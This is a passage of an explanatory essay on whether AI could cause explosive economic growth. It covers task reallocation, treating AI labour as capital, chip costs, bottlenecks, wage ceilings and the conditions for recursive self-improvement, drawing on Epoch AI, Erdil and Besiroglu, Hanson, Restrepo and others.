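If half of the displaced people find work in other tasks, automating 50% of tasks multiplies output by 2.6. In reality, reallocation will probably also be partial. Epoch AI cites research showing that workers have trouble moving between occupations, industries and regions after large economic shocks. Retraining takes time, and it is a poor investment if AI is likely to take over the new task soon too.

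Reallocation also affects growth from year to year. If the automated share rises from 40% to 46% in one year, output grows by about 11% when nobody moves and 19% when everyone does.

Epoch AI has run GATE with such frictions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that under the default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks. They then prevented people from changing tasks, made investors unsure whether AI would ever get beyond 30% of tasks, and reduced the incentive to invest in research. With all three changes, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, but still became explosive around full automation.

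Potlogea and Ho made the three changes together, so their result doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from people being unable to move. They also consider GATE's default growth rates, including 23% for 2027, far too high to be plausible. Their runs are better evidence of how the model behaves than of how the real economy would, and they leave out the time firms need to adopt new technology.

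A lack of reallocation can't prevent explosive growth in GATE, because it only has an effect while some tasks still require people. Once AI can do everything, the economy no longer needs displaced workers to move to other tasks.

Even if AI could do every task, a need for human supervision would limit output. Suppose each digital worker needed three minutes of human attention an hour. If everyone became a supervisor, each person could oversee 20 digital workers, and the economy could do up to 20 times as much of every task as people could do alone. In GATE's production function, that would raise output sevenfold with the same stock of ordinary capital, and 20-fold once capital had grown in proportion. After that, output could grow only as fast as the human population, unless each digital worker needed less attention.

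## Whether AI labour can be treated as ordinary capital

If digital workers could do every task and needed no supervision, the human population would no longer limit output. Firms could buy labour as they buy machines, and an economy that invested enough could keep adding both.

### The accumulation argument

In an ordinary economy, each round of investment in machines adds less output than the one before, because the workforce doesn't grow along with the machines. If capital has an exponent of 0.4 in the production function, doubling the machines raises output by only 32%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Eventually replacement absorbs all investment and growth stops, unless the population grows or technology improves.

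In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson made an early case that AI would remove this limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, has a simpler version, which rests on five premises:

- AI can do all the tasks that human labour does.
- The economy can turn output into digital workers at a steady cost of c dollars each.
- Doubling both labour and ordinary capital doubles output.
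- The economy saves more than it needs to replace what wears out.
- Production needs no other scarce input.

Let K be ordinary capital, L the number of workers and A productivity, so that output is Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a). Once digital workers far outnumber people, the economy's wealth is roughly W = K + cL. Investors get the most output from this wealth when an extra dollar would add the same amount in either form. That happens when a share a of wealth is in ordinary capital and the rest is in digital workers. Then K = aW, L = (1 − a)W/c, and

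Y = A × a^a × ((1 − a)/c)^(1 − a) × W.

Everything in front of W is constant, so doubling wealth doubles output. If the economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its wealth each year,

growth = s × Y/W − δ.

For the American economy in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu use output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. With a = 0.4, these figures make A about 645. If a digital worker costs $15,000, each dollar of wealth produces $1.03 of output a year. An economy that saves 25% of output saves 26 cents of this. Depreciation averages 20 cents per dollar of wealth if ordinary capital loses 5% a year and digital workers lose the 30% that GATE assumes for chips. The economy therefore grows by about 6% a year.

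| Cost per digital worker | Yearly output per dollar of wealth, if A is 645 | Growth if A is 645 | Growth if A is 850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.99 | 30% | 45% |
| $15,000 | $1.03 | 6% | 14% |
| $50,000 | $0.50 | −8% | −4% |
| $300,000 | $0.17 | −16% | −14% |

The last column is for an economy that is about a third more productive. The last row is roughly the price of the ten H100s that Davidson's runtime requirement implies. A negative figure means that digital workers wouldn't produce enough to pay for their own replacement. The economy wouldn't shrink to nothing, but human labour would still determine how large it could get.

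Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic. They set the exponent on capital at 0.3, assume a saving rate of 20% and ignore depreciation. At $15,000 per worker, this gives growth of 30% a year, just enough to count as explosive. Subtracting 20% for depreciation would reduce growth to 10%.

Their figure of $15,000 per digital worker also looks low. They assume that an H100 costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years, and runs at 40% of a top speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, a digital worker needs five eighths of a chip, which costs about $19,000 without energy and $37,500 with it. At the higher cost, their formula gives growth of 16% instead of 30%.

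### When chip prices change

The argument requires so many chips that the cost per worker is unlikely to stay steady. At $15,000 each, enough digital workers to match the 180 million people in the American example would cost $2.7 trillion, about half of what that economy saves in a year. But they would need about 112 million H100s, more than five times as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Buyers would drive up the price long before they got that many. If the cost per worker doubled to $30,000, output per dollar of wealth would fall by a third, and growth of 6% a year would become a decline of 3%.

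High prices would encourage manufacturers to build more factories, so the shortage might be temporary. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that a typical delay of 3.3 years before investment has an effect would reduce growth from 30% a year to about 18.5%. They regard this reduction as minor, but 18.5% is well below their own threshold for explosive growth.

Over longer periods, chips have become much cheaper for the work they do. Halving the cost per worker raises output per dollar of wealth by 52%. The growth formula still holds when prices fall if it uses the current cost and δ includes only physical losses. If 4% of chips fail each year and the rest keep their full capacity, average depreciation is 4.4% instead of 20%. With A at 645, growth is then about 21% a year at $15,000 per worker and 8% at $50,000. The conclusion that AI labour can't sustain growth at $50,000 therefore depends on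 the higher depreciation rate.

Hanson's argument depends on falling computer prices. In his main example, the exponents on labour, ordinary capital and computers add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that capital never wears out. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year while computers only assist people, and by 45% a year once firms can buy machines that substitute for people.

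If computer prices were constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of 2.9% before the change and 4.3% after it. Nearly all of the acceleration in his example therefore comes from falling computer prices, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument it comes from buying more computers at a constant price. So a permanent halt in chip progress would end the rapid growth in Hanson's example but not necessarily in theirs.

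### Work that only people can do

The premise that AI can do all the tasks of labour is not true today. If some tasks still need people, human labour remains an input that investment can't increase, and growth eventually slows again.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are modest because of this kind of bottleneck, which they call a weak link. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts out equal to a person is about a third more productive than the person after ten years. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, automation accounts for around half of past growth and raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. But improving one task has a limited effect. With an elasticity of substitution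 of 0.5 between tasks, an unlimited amount of a task that earns 2% of income raises total output by only about 2%.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to the importance economists give to bottlenecks. Growth forecasts also depend on assumptions about the speed of automation. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% by then.

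Output can also grow a great deal before weak links stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which people keep 10% of tasks, everyone moves into those tasks, and AI does an unlimited amount of the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. That would be growth of 26% a year if spread over 20 years, or 6% a year over 80 years. They think automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, which implies average growth of 12 to 17% a year. Their timeline relies on forecasts of how much more training compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest, and nobody has been able to test those forecasts on the hardest tasks.

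In Hanson's model, a few human-only jobs slow growth less. If such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original exponent, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But his production function lets a very large amount of one input make up for a shortage of another, so output has no ceiling. If the elasticity of substitution were below one, the human-only jobs would cap output.

Many digital workers would also need robots to do physical work, which raises their average cost. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that advanced industrial robots, such as those used for spot welding, cost around $100,000 each. If a third of digital workers needed one, the average cost per worker would rise from $15,000 to about $48,000. With 20% depreciation, that is enough to make growth negative in both columns of the table. The accumulation argument therefore has to include the cost of robots, although that cost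 could fall a long way. Robots should get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and one robot could work several shifts a day.

### Whether doubling the inputs doubles output

Economists usually defend constant returns to scale by imagining a copy of the whole economy. A second set of identical factories and workers should produce as much as the first. The argument fails if the copy needs land, minerals or energy that the economy can't duplicate.

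Suppose such fixed inputs earn 10% of all income. Doubling machines and digital workers then raises output by only 87%, so output per dollar of wealth declines as the economy grows. In the example with 6% growth, growth would stop once wealth had increased about 12-fold. That increase would be 150-fold if fixed inputs earned 5% of income and 3.5-fold if they earned 20%.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that the physical limits to growth are far away. By its figures, the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Even if every product still needed as much land and energy as it does now, output could grow about 67-fold, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year. These figures show that the planet has room for a much larger economy, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly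 anyone could build the power stations and transmission lines, or get permission to build them.

Research could compensate for fixed inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that, over the long run, each 1% increase in research effort has raised American productivity by about 0.32%. If AI could do both research and production, growth would keep accelerating as long as machines and digital workers together had an exponent above 0.68. Fixed inputs could then earn almost a third of income without stopping this acceleration. But the estimate is based on human research, and returns to research might fall as easier discoveries run out.

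Demand is also a problem. A country that doubles its population doubles its customers as well as its workers. Digital workers don't buy groceries or houses, so the existing population would have to consume everything that the economy doesn't invest. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes rapid growth harder, especially if AI doesn't speed up the invention of new products. They reply that most people live far below the standards of the rich, and that raising everyone to that level would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

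### Looking for the change in economic data

If capital were replacing labour on a large scale, it should show up in national accounts. William Nordhaus proposed tests of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He looked for signs such as a rising capital share of income and faster productivity growth. Most of his tests showed no sign of an approaching explosion in growth, and he concluded that one was not near. The share of American business income that goes to information technology gives no sign of one either, since it is lower now than in the late 1990s.

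Such tests can show that capital has not yet replaced labour, but they may give little warning before it does. When tasks are complements, income shifts to the scarce ones. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks and supplies 100 times as much of each as people supply of each remaining task. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people would still earn 92% of the income from all these tasks. Judged by income shares alone, human labour would seem to grow more important until AI took over the last tasks. Measuring what AI can do and what it costs to run is likely to reveal the change sooner.

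### How AI labour differs from machines

A digital worker combines a chip, which can do a limited amount of work at a time, with a model, which any number of chips can run at once. A software update can improve every copy of a model within days, whereas a better lathe design doesn't improve the lathes already in use. If a is 0.4 in the growth formula, software that became 10% more efficient each year would add about 6% a year to output without any new chips. Treating AI labour as ordinary capital leaves out this gain and the increasing returns from training a model once and copying it many times.

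Chips can also switch tasks quickly. If an insurer needs fewer AI claims handlers, the chips that ran them can run AI programmers the same day, while a factory built for one product may stand idle when demand falls. An economy of digital workers should therefore adjust faster than one that relies on specialised machines.

Moving compute to harder work, though, can sharply reduce the number of workers it supplies. Under GATE's default requirements, compute that supplies a million digital workers on a task halfway up its scale would supply only about 5,600 on a task three quarters of the way up. A single value of c omits this difference. It is too bold to assume that an economy can buy workers for its hardest tasks at the price it pays for workers on easy tasks.

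Developers can copy an AI model freely, but they have to recover the cost of training it, so they charge users more than the cost of the chips, especially if they have few competitors. GATE avoids this problem because its planner can use every AI model at cost. Since every copy of a model shares the same weights, a fault in an update can affect all of them at once. Firms may respond by keeping people or other systems in reserve, which adds to the supervision that already limits how much AI labour they can use.

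Treating AI labour as ordinary capital probably underestimates how fast its quantity can grow while software is improving rapidly. It also overestimates how much the extra labour is worth, because the tasks that remain are the ones where digital workers cost the most or still need people.

### A ceiling on wages

An employer who can buy a digital worker has no reason to pay a person more for the same work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this idea to a long-run model in which AI can eventually do every kind of work and the supply of compute grows without limit. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves, so wages can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them.

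The ceiling depends on how many chips the job takes. At the earlier user cost of $17,600 a year for an H100, leaving out electricity, it would be about $3,500 a year for work that takes a fifth of a chip, $17,600 for work that takes one chip, and $580,000 for a task that takes 33, which is GATE's requirement for the hardest tasks.

While compute is scarce, it can be worth far more than chips cost to make, which raises the ceiling. At one H100 per person, replacing the 3.6 billion people in GATE's labour force would take about 180 times as many chips as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Even if AI could already do everything, most people would keep their jobs until chip supply caught up. If the last obstacle were a lack of better algorithms instead, some workers' pay could drop suddenly when AI learned the only task they had left.

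Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which need not. In the model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but the wage ceiling applies there too, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above that ceiling.

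Wages can stay under the ceiling and still be higher than they are today. Restrepo shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, they could in principle set up an area without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that compute and human labour are the only scarce inputs. If owners of AI outbid everyone else for land and energy, people in the AI-free area couldn't produce as much as they used to.

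Hanson reaches a gloomier conclusion about wages than Restrepo. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper in terms of goods, and wages fall with them, possibly below what people need to live on. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed amount of goods, and so does the ceiling on wages. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because compute keeps growing and the workforce doesn't. In both models, people could become richer if they owned enough of the capital.

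In Restrepo's model, the economy grows as fast as its supply of compute, or about 1.3 times as fast if AI also does research and the earlier estimate of 0.32 holds. Growth never explodes, because he takes the growth rate of compute as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a richer economy buys more compute, which raises output further, so growth can accelerate.

### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

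AI could also speed up its own development without more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this would produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if human research labour and compute stay constant.

Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI systems more capable of helping to find it. Cunningham and colleagues add up these two effects. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly flow of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates. If the flow rises by only 0.8%, it lags behind the gain in efficiency, so growth slows.

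They compare this condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that to meet the condition, each additional point would have to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive. Reported gains among engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would have to quadruple, but at 9% per point it would rise only 2.4-fold. On these figures, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been getting stronger.

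Neither number is precise. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure could be too high if engineers report how much faster they write code, since Demirer and colleagues found that coding gains shrink greatly by the time a product is released. It could also quickly become outdated if agents start doing parts of research that people now do.

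The test is also narrower than the accumulation argument. It holds compute constant, so an economy could fail it and still grow rapidly by buying more digital workers. An AI company could pass it with little effect on the economy if its systems became much better at improving algorithms but not at other work. Shortages of data, experiments or human judgement could also end an acceleration.

Rapid progress also isn't enough to show that the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, progress can be rapid without small improvements amplifying each other, and this amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. The world's AI computing power recently tripled in a year, which could have produced fast progress even if AI had contributed nothing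 to research. To separate the effect of added computing power from AI's own contribution, researchers would need figures that AI companies mostly keep private, such as how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
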